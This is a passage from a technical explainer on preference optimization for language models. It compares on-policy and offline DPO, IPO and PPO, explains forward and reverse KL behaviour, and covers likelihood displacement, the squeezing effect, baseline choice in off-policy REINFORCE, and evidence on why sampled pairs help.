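| Offline DPO or IPO | No | Yes | 0.82 (0.04) | 1.0 (0.0) | 11.8 (14.0) |
| On-policy RWR | Yes | No | 0.88 (0.01) | 65.5 (36.7) | 15.8 (9.3) |
| On-policy PPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 (0.01) | 20.5 (25.4) | 15.8 (11.1) |
| On-policy DPO or IPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 (0.01) | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |

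On-policy DPO or IPO was best or tied for best on every task, but how much sampling and the negative gradient each contributed varied by task. On the bandit, on-policy sampling alone beat a negative gradient alone. In Min Length, the negative gradient alone did better than sampling alone. Offline DPO matched on-policy DPO there, and sampling only cut the time to converge from 1.3 hours to 0.4. In Skew Length, on-policy DPO did better than offline DPO, but the offline runs varied so much that the size of the difference is uncertain.

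PPO uses both on-policy sampling and negative gradients, but it still did worse than on-policy DPO on the two length tasks after 5 to 7 hours of training. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that comparing responses directly gives a stronger and less noisy signal from each batch. They don't claim that on-policy DPO would always beat PPO.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Tajwar and colleagues propose a single explanation for both benefits. They argue that on-policy sampling and negative gradients each make training mode-seeking, so the policy quickly concentrates on some good responses instead of slowly raising the probability of all of them. Their analysis compares two ways to measure how far a policy $p$ is from the best policy $q$:

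$$\text{Forward: } \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_j q_j\log\frac{q_j}{p_j}\qquad\qquad \text{Reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes the forward and reverse KL divergences by the source of the samples. The forward KL averages over responses from the target distribution, so it is large when the policy gives very low probability to responses that are common under the target. The reverse KL averages over the policy's own responses, so it is large when the policy often generates responses that are rare under the target.

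The standard RLHF objective is equivalent to a reverse KL. Substituting DPO's formula for the reward into that objective gives, for each prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the policy, so maximizing the objective minimizes the reverse KL from the policy to the best policy $\pi^*$. Offline supervised methods minimize a forward KL. A method that weights each response from the reference policy by $F(x,y)$ has a target proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)F(x,y)$. This target equals $\pi^*$ only when the weights are proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, as in RWR. Best-of-N has a somewhat different target.

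The usual illustration of mode-seeking fits a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Minimizing the reverse KL places the curve on one peak, and minimizing the forward KL spreads it over both. Tajwar and colleagues show that even when the policy can match the target exactly, it takes a different path there under each divergence. This matters because developers usually stop training before the policy reaches the target.

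### One update on three responses

Suppose the policy is a table with one adjustable number $f_j$, a logit, for each response, so that $p_j=e^{f_j}/\sum_k e^{f_k}$. The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)}{\partial f_j}=p_j-q_j \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)}{\partial f_j}=p_j\left[\log\frac{p_j}{q_j}-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

Gradient descent moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient. The next table shows one step with a learning rate of 1. Answers A and B are equally good, but the policy currently assigns A a higher probability than B, and assigns most of its probability to a bad answer.

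| | A (good) | B (good) | C (bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability $p$ | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Target probability $q$ | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Change in logit, forward KL | +0.15 | +0.35 | −0.50 |
| Change in logit, reverse KL | +0.36 | +0.23 | −0.59 |
| New probability, forward KL | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| New probability, reverse KL | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.37 |

The forward KL changes each logit by the gap between the answer's target and current probabilities, so B rises most. The reverse KL multiplies each change by the answer's current probability, so A rises most even though A and B have the same target. After one step, the policy gives a good answer 63% of the time with the reverse KL and 57% with the forward KL. But the reverse KL has pushed A past its target, and later steps would have to correct this.

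Tajwar and colleagues prove that the reverse KL changes the ratio between two responses more strongly in three cases. In the first, both responses have the same current probability $p$ but different targets, $q_1>q_2$. The reverse KL then separates them faster if

$$p>\frac{q_1-q_2}{\log q_1-\log q_2}$$

The right-hand side always lies between the two targets. For targets of 0.2 and 0.1, it is about 0.144. If both responses have a current probability of 0.3, a reverse KL step changes their log-ratio by 0.21, and a forward KL step changes it by 0.10. If both have a current probability of 0.05, the reverse KL step changes it by 0.035.

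In the second case, both responses have the same target, well above their current probabilities, and the reverse KL favors the one that is already more likely. In the third, the shared target is well below both current probabilities, and the reverse KL reduces the more likely response's probability more.

Minimizing the reverse KL is a slow way to raise the probability of responses that the policy almost never produces. Suppose there are only two responses, each with a target probability of 0.5, and the policy gives one of them a probability of 0.001. A gradient step on the forward KL raises that response's logit about 70 times as much as the same step on the reverse KL. Offline training can't fully benefit from this larger update because its samples come from the reference policy, which rarely produces the response.

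This seems to conflict with the finding that sampling helps most when the best responses are rare. Sampling likely helps in that case because the policy can reach those responses gradually. In Min Length, the policy can first learn to write slightly shorter responses, then sample again and find even shorter ones. The three-response example has no intermediate steps.

### From a table of probabilities to real losses

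The theorem assumes exact gradients and a separate logit for each response. Language model training estimates gradients from samples, and changing a parameter to favor one response also affects many others. The reverse KL result is therefore only an analogy for what happens in a real model.

The analogy is weaker still for DPO and IPO because, as Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge, these losses do not minimize the reverse KL. Their proof for DPO and IPO shows that for any chosen response, there is some rejected response for which training with a negative gradient widens the gap between the two at least as much as training without one. It doesn't show that real datasets contain such pairs. The negative gradient also can't make the chosen response itself more likely if the model changes that favor the chosen and rejected responses point in similar directions.

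Tajwar and colleagues also argue that the probability taken from rejected responses goes mainly to responses the policy already prefers. For example, if three responses have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and one step only lowers the log-probability of the third, the first can rise to 0.71 while the second falls to 0.26, even though it wasn't rejected. However, DPO raises the log-probability of the chosen response with the same weight as it lowers that of the rejected one. If each response has its own logit, the side effects on other responses cancel, so a DPO update doesn't change their probabilities relative to one another.

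For on-policy samples, whether a method has a negative gradient matters less than it seems. Subtracting a constant from the weights of all responses doesn't change the expected update, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own samples. RWR gives every response a positive weight, but subtracting the average weight would make some of them negative without changing the expected update. The main benefit of a negative gradient would then be less noise, which is close to what Tajwar and colleagues conjecture. This equivalence fails for offline data because the responses come from a different policy.

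### Later evidence for and against mode-seeking

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) supports the link between on-policy data and mode-seeking. It attributes the fact that reinforcement learning makes a model forget less than supervised fine-tuning does to on-policy data rather than the KL penalty. In a simulation with an old and a new mode, minimizing the reverse KL moved probability to the new mode while largely preserving the old one, but minimizing the forward KL damaged the old one. In language models, supervised training on samples from the starting policy still caused forgetting, but generating new samples every epoch greatly reduced it.

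Other experiments compare the two directions of the KL penalty, with conflicting results. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) found that a forward KL penalty toward the sampling policy made training more stable but led to worse final performance than a reverse one. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also found that a reverse KL penalty worked better for mathematics on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), the reverse KL produced a single style of solution, while the forward KL produced several and improved accuracy for both single and repeated attempts.

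These papers test the theory only indirectly. They change how training measures drift from an earlier policy, whereas Tajwar and colleagues compare two measures of distance from the best policy. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding a forward KL penalty to the reward doesn't make training minimize a forward KL.

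GX-Chen and colleagues also dispute that the direction of the KL explains why policies concentrate on a few responses. A flexible model can match a target with several peaks by minimizing either divergence, so they focus on the target itself. Under the standard objective, the best policy's log-ratio between two responses is

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

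If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, then with $\beta=0.001$ the better one ends up $e^{100}$ times as likely as the other. If their rewards are equal, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference policy for any $\beta$. A policy can therefore concentrate on one kind of response simply because it has reached its target distribution.

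Changing the direction of the penalty doesn't necessarily prevent this. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a bound for the forward KL penalty. Suppose one strategy has a reward 0.1 higher than any other and starts with a probability of 20%. With $\beta=0.001$, the bound implies that the optimal policy uses that strategy at least 99.2% of the time.

Policies can also concentrate without a KL penalty. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that in a bandit with several good answers, REINFORCE and GRPO without the penalty eventually settle on a single answer if the learning rate is small enough. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes collapse to maximizing average reward and finds that the KL penalty counteracts it.

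Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, returns to the classical explanation that the model can't represent its target. One of his examples has five possible answers, three of them correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and nearly preserves the starting model's balance among correct answers. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. With a small enough $\beta$, the standard objective prefers the second. Neither policy is optimal, but a model that could represent only these two would collapse onto one answer.

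None of these papers contradicts the theorem about individual steps, but they show that a policy's loss of variety alone isn't evidence that the reverse KL caused it.

The role of negative gradients is harder to fit into the theory. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems using only correct or only incorrect samples. Raising the probability of correct answers improved single-attempt accuracy but lowered the chance of solving a problem in many attempts. Training only against incorrect answers improved on the starting model for every number of attempts up to 256, and often matched or beat PPO and GRPO. This is the opposite of what one would expect if negative gradients mainly made a policy concentrate on a few answers.

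With exactly on-policy samples and equal weights, the average update would be the same in both cases, because raising the total probability of correct answers lowers the total probability of incorrect ones by the same amount. So the difference must come from something the average update leaves out, such as sampling noise, large steps or reuse of samples. The three-response example includes none of these.

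Two other papers give a mixed picture of how useful negative examples are. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found a phase of training in which each additional negative example improved accuracy about ten times as much as an additional positive one. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) removed the negative weights from GRPO and found that the likelihood of correct answers then rose more on some questions and less on others.

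A newer method co-written by Tajwar appears to favor maximum likelihood, which the 2024 theory treats as mode-covering. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) samples from the current policy but maximizes the logarithm of its success probability $P$ on each problem, where ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes $P$ itself. It reports better results than GRPO on all tested models and tasks. As *RL2ML* (2026) shows, the gradients differ only by a factor:

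$$\nabla_\theta\log P=\frac{1}{P}\,\nabla_\theta P$$

Under the new objective, a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time gets a weight of 100, while one it solves half the time gets a weight of 2. On any single problem, both gradients point in the same direction. The method therefore gives more weight to difficult problems but doesn't directly encourage a wider range of correct answers to each one. Its success is therefore compatible with mode-seeking among the responses to a single prompt.

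## Why can lowering the probability of old responses backfire?

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose training lowers both log-ratios from 0, the chosen response's to −2 and the rejected response's to −6. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin is $0.1\times(-2)-0.1\times(-6)=0.4$ and the loss is about 0.513, down from 0.693 at the start. But the chosen response is now only about 14% as likely as it was under the reference policy, since $e^{-2}\approx0.135$.

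When both responses in a pair lose probability, it must go to responses outside the pair. Tang and colleagues also saw winning responses lose probability, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses toward zero.

This couldn't happen if every response had its own logit, but in a language model, pushing one response down can drag others with it.

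### Pairs of similar responses

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement. The average log-probability of the chosen responses falls even as the loss falls. This is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

They produced both kinds by training on one prompt per run. Each prompt was a statement that the model had to agree or disagree with in one word. The table shows the largest drop in the chosen answer's probability during DPO, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

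| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen answer | Notable answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
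| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two answers were opposites, the probability went mainly to variants of the chosen one, but when they meant almost the same thing, some of it often went to an answer with the opposite meaning. IPO gave similar results.

The model turns the text so far into a vector $h$ and computes each token's logit as the dot product of $h$ with that token's own vector. To favor "No" over "Never", DPO moves $h$ in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Suppose "No" is $(1,0)$, "Never" is $(1.5,1)$ and "Yes" is $(-1,0)$. Adding the difference, $(-0.5,-1)$, to $h$ changes the logits by −0.5 for "No", −1.75 for "Never" and +0.5 for "Yes". If the policy started with 85% "No", 10% "Yes" and 5% "Never", it ends up with about 75%, 24% and 1%. "Yes" gains because "Never" is more strongly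 negative than "No" in this example, so moving $h$ away from "Never" also moves it toward "Yes". The example keeps the token vectors fixed, but real training changes them too.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score, CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity):

$$\text{CHES}=\langle S_w,S_l\rangle-\|S_w\|^2$$

Here $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sums of the vectors $h$ over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. The researchers ranked UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict these changes.

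Displacement can also make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two responses to unsafe prompts, then trained the models with DPO to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates on test prompts fell similarly.

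These models had generated their own training pairs, so displacement can happen without responses from another source. DPO on human-labeled responses from a varied set of other models did not cause displacement. Sampling pairs once from the starting model can therefore do more harm than using outside data if the two responses in a pair are too alike.

Displacement is probably often harmless in general chat, where many answers are acceptable and DPO has worked well. Mathematics is riskier because, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out, only a few responses to a problem are correct.

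### Pushing down a response that is already unlikely

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a related problem that comes from the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. Suppose a gradient step of size $\eta$ lowers the log-probability of token $l$, and $p_v$ is the current probability of token $v$. The logits change by

$$\Delta z_l=-\eta\,(1-p_l),\qquad \Delta z_v=+\eta\,p_v\ \text{ for every other token } v$$

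The most likely of the other tokens gets the largest boost. The table shows one step with $\eta=1$, applied either to an unlikely token, D, or to the most likely token, A.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

A gained ten percentage points, but D had only one to lose, so most of A's gain came from B and C, which the step did not target. Pushing down A instead took about ten points from A, and every other response gained.

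Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that, for a single prediction, training against a rejected token always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other token. The effect tends to be stronger when the distribution is more concentrated and when the rejected token is less likely.

DPO also raises the probability of the chosen response, but this doesn't cancel the squeezing. Once the two responses differ by a word, the model predicts each next token from different preceding text, so DPO directly applies only downward pressure to the rest of the rejected response.

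Offline pairs make squeezing more likely because their rejected responses may start out improbable and become even less likely during training. DPO reduces its updates once the policy separates a pair well, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) argues that this reduction is often too weak for "easy negatives", responses the model already ranks low.

To see where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland trained small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked many kinds of responses. During offline DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected ones and paraphrases of both all lost probability. But the total log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. The log-probability of the chosen responses themselves had risen less during ordinary supervised training, from −130 to −90. A policy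 this concentrated on its most likely tokens may start repeating phrases. More supervised training before DPO made the distribution more concentrated and caused responses to lose probability faster during DPO.

### Negative examples from the current policy

Under on-policy sampling, the policy has to generate a response before training can lower its probability. In the example above, it would generate D only once in 100 samples, so the average push on D would be a hundredth as strong, and A would gain about 0.1 points instead of ten. In general, if a token is wrong and has probability $p$, the average downward push on its logit is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This push shrinks toward zero as the token becomes rare, whereas a fixed dataset contains the rejected response in every epoch, however unlikely it has become.

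Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why on-policy sampling matters for losses with large negative gradients. They did not test this explanation, because on-policy responses change every round and are hard to track.

Zhu and colleagues provide evidence that fresh negative examples can be safe. Their table for Qwen2.5-Math-7B gives the share of problems solved in one attempt and the share solved in at least one of 256 attempts.

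| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| Both, with correct answers weighted at 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

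When the model was trained only on incorrect answers, its single-attempt accuracy on MATH rose by 12.5 points, and its answers stayed almost as varied as before. The differences on AIME 2025 are less reliable because it has only 30 problems, so each one changes accuracy by 3.3 points.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain to the model's prior knowledge. When a wrong answer loses probability, other answers gain in proportion to the probability they already have. The same softmax rule causes squeezing, so it helps only if the likely alternatives are good. Their experiments used only Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics. Performance declined after hundreds of steps of training on negative examples alone, but not when training also included correct answers at a tenth of the usual weight.

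### Weighting old successes and failures differently

The opposite weighting seems to work better for old samples. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study a method called AsymRE, which trains on responses from an older policy $\mu$ by maximizing

$$J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r(y)-V)\log\pi(y)\big]$$

The baseline $V$ decides which responses count as failures. Changing it affects the average update for old samples, though not for on-policy ones. If each response has its own logit $z_y$ and $\bar r$ is the average reward under $\mu$, the logits move at a rate proportional to

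$$\mu(y)\,(r(y)-V)\;-\;(\bar r-V)\,\pi(y)$$

Setting $V=\bar r$, the usual choice, removes the second term. The remaining term depends on the old policy's probabilities, not the current ones, so each logit moves at a constant speed forever. The response with the largest value of $\mu(y)(r(y)-V)$ eventually gets all the probability, even if a rarer response is better.

For example, suppose the old policy writes responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0.7, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.59. The push on each response is its probability times the difference between its reward and the baseline. With a baseline of 0.59, the pushes are +0.077, +0.041 and −0.118. A has the largest push, so it ends up with all the probability, although B has the highest reward. With a baseline of 0.39, which is 0.2 below the average, the policy settles at 89% A and 11% B.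 If this policy writes the next samples and the baseline is set 0.2 below their average reward, B rises to 26%.

Arnal and colleagues prove that the policy never gets worse in this setting if the baseline is below the average reward. With a baseline at or above the average, the policy can get worse and usually ends up producing only one response. Setting the baseline too low slows learning, so they recommend keeping it only slightly below the average.

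They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, updating the model that wrote the samples only every 250 steps. Correct answers had a reward of 1 and incorrect ones −1. With each group's mean reward as the baseline, all seven runs collapsed. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training much more stable. If half the answers in a group are correct, the lower baseline gives correct answers a weight of 1.1 and incorrect ones −0.9, instead of 1 and −1.

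Lowering the baseline by 0.1 is the same as adding $0.1\log\pi(y)$ to the objective for every sample, right or wrong. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both interpret AsymRE this way, as REINFORCE plus imitation of the older policy. So part of the benefit may come from staying close to that policy rather than from the balance between successes and failures. The method also makes every answer in a group slightly more likely when all of them are wrong.

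An independent test gave mixed results. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), AsymRE averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 46.4%, both with off-policy data. AsymRE scored 9 points higher than GRPO on MATH500 but about 4 points lower on each of two competition benchmarks, AMC23 and AIME 2025.

Equal weights may not be enough for balance either. *ASymPO* (2026) notes that in asynchronous training, where samples arrive late, successes and failures can have very different log-probabilities under the current policy, so their contributions to the loss don't cancel even if the weights add up to zero.

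### Keeping the chosen response likely

The simplest remedy for DPO is to add a supervised term, $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, to its loss. With $\lambda=0.1$, a fall of 2 in the chosen response's log-probability adds 0.2 to the loss. Leaving out the supervised term's initial value, the loss for the pair with log-ratios of −2 and −6 would rise from 0.693 to 0.713, so this change would no longer count as an improvement. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding such a term prevented the drop in refusal rates.

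Removing pairs whose two responses were similar raised refusal rates further. Training used only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, corrected for length because the original score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Filtering this strictly is practical only if pairs are easy to produce, and the scores have to be computed for each model.

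Ren and Sutherland instead included the rejected responses in the supervised training, which made them more likely before DPO. This weakened the squeezing, and other responses lost probability more slowly. AI judges compared the resulting model with one whose supervised training had used only the chosen responses.

| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, ChatGPT as judge | Win rate, Claude 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
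| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The extra training on worse responses hurt slightly at first but paid off after DPO. The two judges disagree on how much.

Newer methods change the DPO loss itself. *ACPO* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, restrains the chosen and rejected sides of the loss unequally. Under standard DPO, the chosen response's log-ratio rose briefly, then fell markedly after step 1,000. Under ACPO, it stayed fairly steady, and the gap between the chosen and rejected log-ratios was slightly larger. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability collapses. When added to DPO, its regularization term kept the chosen responses about as likely as before training.

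## Why can sampling help if it adds no new information about preferences?

A fixed reward model's labels on new responses add no information about people's preferences beyond the comparisons the model was fitted to. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that under ideal conditions the reward model and the new samples make no difference. They also show that both help in practice and test six explanations for why. They favor the generation-verification gap, the idea that judging a response is simpler to learn than writing a good one. Their results are compatible with this explanation, but most are also compatible with at least one of the others.

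### What a reward model can pass on

RLHF is a chain of steps. People's preferences $H$ shape a dataset $D$, the developer fits a reward model $r$ to $D$, and the reward model produces labels $L$ for new responses. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, applies to any such chain:

$$I(H;L)\;\le\; I(H;r)\;\le\; I(H;D)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much information one variable contains about another. Each step can lose information about $H$ but can't add any. The reward model also has general knowledge from its starting checkpoint, but an offline method can start from the same checkpoint.

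Swamy and colleagues add that a language model normally can't delete a token, so learning to recover from mistakes, the usual benefit of practice, doesn't obviously apply either.

However, the inequality does not account for how much computation it takes to extract information. The product of two large primes contains all the information about its factors, but being given the factors still saves a great deal of work.

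### When both methods find the same policy

Offline training can fit a policy directly to preference pairs by treating $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ as the reward of a response. Swamy and colleagues prove that this gives the same policy as RLHF under these assumptions:

- The reward models and the policies represent the same set of reward functions. Every available reward function equals $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ for some available policy, and the reverse.
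- Both methods maximize the Bradley-Terry likelihood of the same preference pairs.
- Every optimization reaches its exact optimum.
- There is no reference policy. The reinforcement learning step maximizes the reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are, with equal weight on each.

The theorem holds for any number of pairs and any coverage. Both methods maximize the same likelihood over the same functions, so the best reward function is $\hat r=\log\hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that offline training finds. The policy that maximizes reward plus entropy is then

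$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\hat r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\hat r(x,y')}}=\frac{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}\hat\pi(y'\mid x)}=\hat\pi(y\mid x)$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and people preferred A in three out of four comparisons. The best-fitting reward gap is $\log 3\approx1.10$, and the reinforcement learning step turns it into a policy that writes A 75% of the time. Fitting the policy directly to the comparisons also gives 75%.

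A similar theorem covers DPO with a reference policy, at $\beta=1$. It also assumes that the policy class contains the best of all possible policies for DPO's loss and the best for the same loss without the reference policy. If the reference policy in the example writes A only 20% of the time, both methods end up writing A 43% of the time.

Swamy and colleagues also found a case in which sampling has no effect on the average update, whatever the model can represent. The method SPIN uses a human demonstration as the chosen response and the policy's own sample as the rejected one. When the loss is linear, the samples' contribution to the gradient averages to zero, leaving only the gradient of ordinary supervised training.

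### The gap that remained

To test whether the theory holds in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. The policy and the reward model started from the same supervised checkpoint and trained for one pass on the same human comparisons. They were also the same size, except that the reward model had one extra linear layer. The researchers then sampled 25 summaries per prompt, scored them with the reward model, and applied the DPO loss to the best and the worst.

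The loss, optimizer and settings were the same in every run. The reference policy was the model that had written the sampled summaries or, for offline DPO, the supervised model. GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with human-written summaries of 600 posts. The win rates below are averaged over three seeds and come from a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that was submitted to a 2026 conference.

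| Training | Passes of DPO | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 0 | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Human pairs | 1 | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Sampled pairs from the starting model | 1 | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Human pairs twice | 2 | 52.2% | not reported |
| Human pairs, then sampled pairs from the resulting model | 2 | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With one pass each, the sampled pairs gave a win rate about 6 points higher at both sizes. With two passes, the gap at 1.4 billion parameters was 7.1 points. A win rate on 600 posts has a standard error of about 2 points, so a gap that appears in all three comparisons is probably real.

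Swamy and colleagues also calculated the training objective itself, because the sampled pairs might have helped only by teaching the model to write responses that GPT-4o rates highly. The objective combines the likelihood of the human preferences with a KL penalty estimated from new samples. Adding sampled pairs after offline DPO improved the objective too.

The paper calls training on the sampled pairs online DPO, but all the samples were generated once, before the run began. Measured by the synchronization interval, a run on the starting model's samples is therefore offline. If the run follows offline DPO, the samples are refreshed once, between the two stages. The experiment shows that a reward model's labels on the model's own responses can help, but it doesn't test whether new responses have to be generated as the policy changes.

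The setup also matches the theorem only loosely, because sharing a network doesn't guarantee that the reward model and the policy's implied reward can represent the same functions. The reward model can assign any number to a finished summary, but the policy's implied reward has to be a sum of log-probabilities, with a valid distribution at every token.

### The value of new samples and the control of drift

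Swamy and colleagues first consider the view, which they attribute to Tang and colleagues, that samples from the current policy are valuable in themselves. They object on theoretical grounds that, given a fixed reward model, one could compute the best policy without sampling by working backward from complete responses to the first token. For a real language model, that would mean going through every possible response, so sampling may still be the only practical way to find a good policy. Swamy and colleagues also ran no experiment on this point, and Tang and colleagues' shuffling test remains evidence that timing matters for IPO.

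Online training might instead control drift from the reference policy better, as the theory of coverage predicts. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but give four reasons why it can't be the full explanation:

- Adding a KL penalty based on new samples to DPO doesn't fully close the gap to online methods.
- SimPO, an offline method with no reference policy, does well on several benchmarks.
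- Online methods also win on some tasks where staying close to the reference policy hardly matters.
- Their own runs used the same regularizer for human and sampled pairs, and the gap remained.

The last reason is weaker than it looks because using the same regularizer for both runs doesn't control drift equally in both. DPO constrains log-ratios only on the responses in its data, so it controls the policy's own responses better when the data includes them.

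### Easier optimization

Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, so a difference in how easily the two losses train could have affected their result. That difference can't explain a gap between two runs that both use the DPO loss. Redundant data can still make a problem easier to solve. Swamy and colleagues compare this to a Sudoku puzzle, where filling in more squares saves work even if the original squares already determine the solution. The sampled pairs might help a policy in the same way.

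If redundant pairs make optimization easier, more of them should help more. Sampling summaries for additional prompts nearly tripled the training set, but the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger. This is good evidence that further samples add little, but the first batch may already have provided all the benefit that redundant pairs can give.

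### Broader data for reward models

Reward models may make better use of varied data than policies do, since the best public reward models train on very varied data. The human comparisons in these experiments also involved summaries from many sources. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues replaced those comparisons with pairs written by the supervised starting model and labeled by GPT-4o. If variety were the reason for the gap, the gap should have shrunk. The table gives the paper's win rates for Pythia 1.4B.

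| Training | Original human comparisons | Model's own pairs, GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 56.8% |
| Sampled pairs from the starting model | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Offline DPO, then sampled pairs | 59.3% | 65.2% |

Swamy and colleagues emphasize the last row, where sampled pairs still added 8.4 points to offline DPO, compared with 9.6 before. But that row includes an extra pass of training, and they report no second offline pass on the new data. With one pass each, the gap shrank from 6.4 to 2.0 points.

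They consider this unsurprising, since both runs now used summaries from the starting model and differed mainly in who labeled them. But it suggests that much of the original gap came from who wrote the summaries, not from the reward model. GPT-4o was both labeler and judge, which may also have helped offline DPO, since it learned directly from the judge's labels.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

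An explicit reward model outputs one score for a complete response. DPO trains an implicit reward model, $\beta\,\rho_\theta(y)$. Earlier studies found that explicit reward models are more accurate on unfamiliar responses, but those studies compared models that differed in two ways, since DPO's reward is a sum over tokens and includes the reference policy.

To separate these, Swamy and colleagues trained a third kind of reward model, which uses the policy's log-probability without a reference policy. The table shows the likelihood each kind assigned to held-out human preferences; random guessing would give 0.5.

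| Reward model | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit score | 0.593 | 0.610 |
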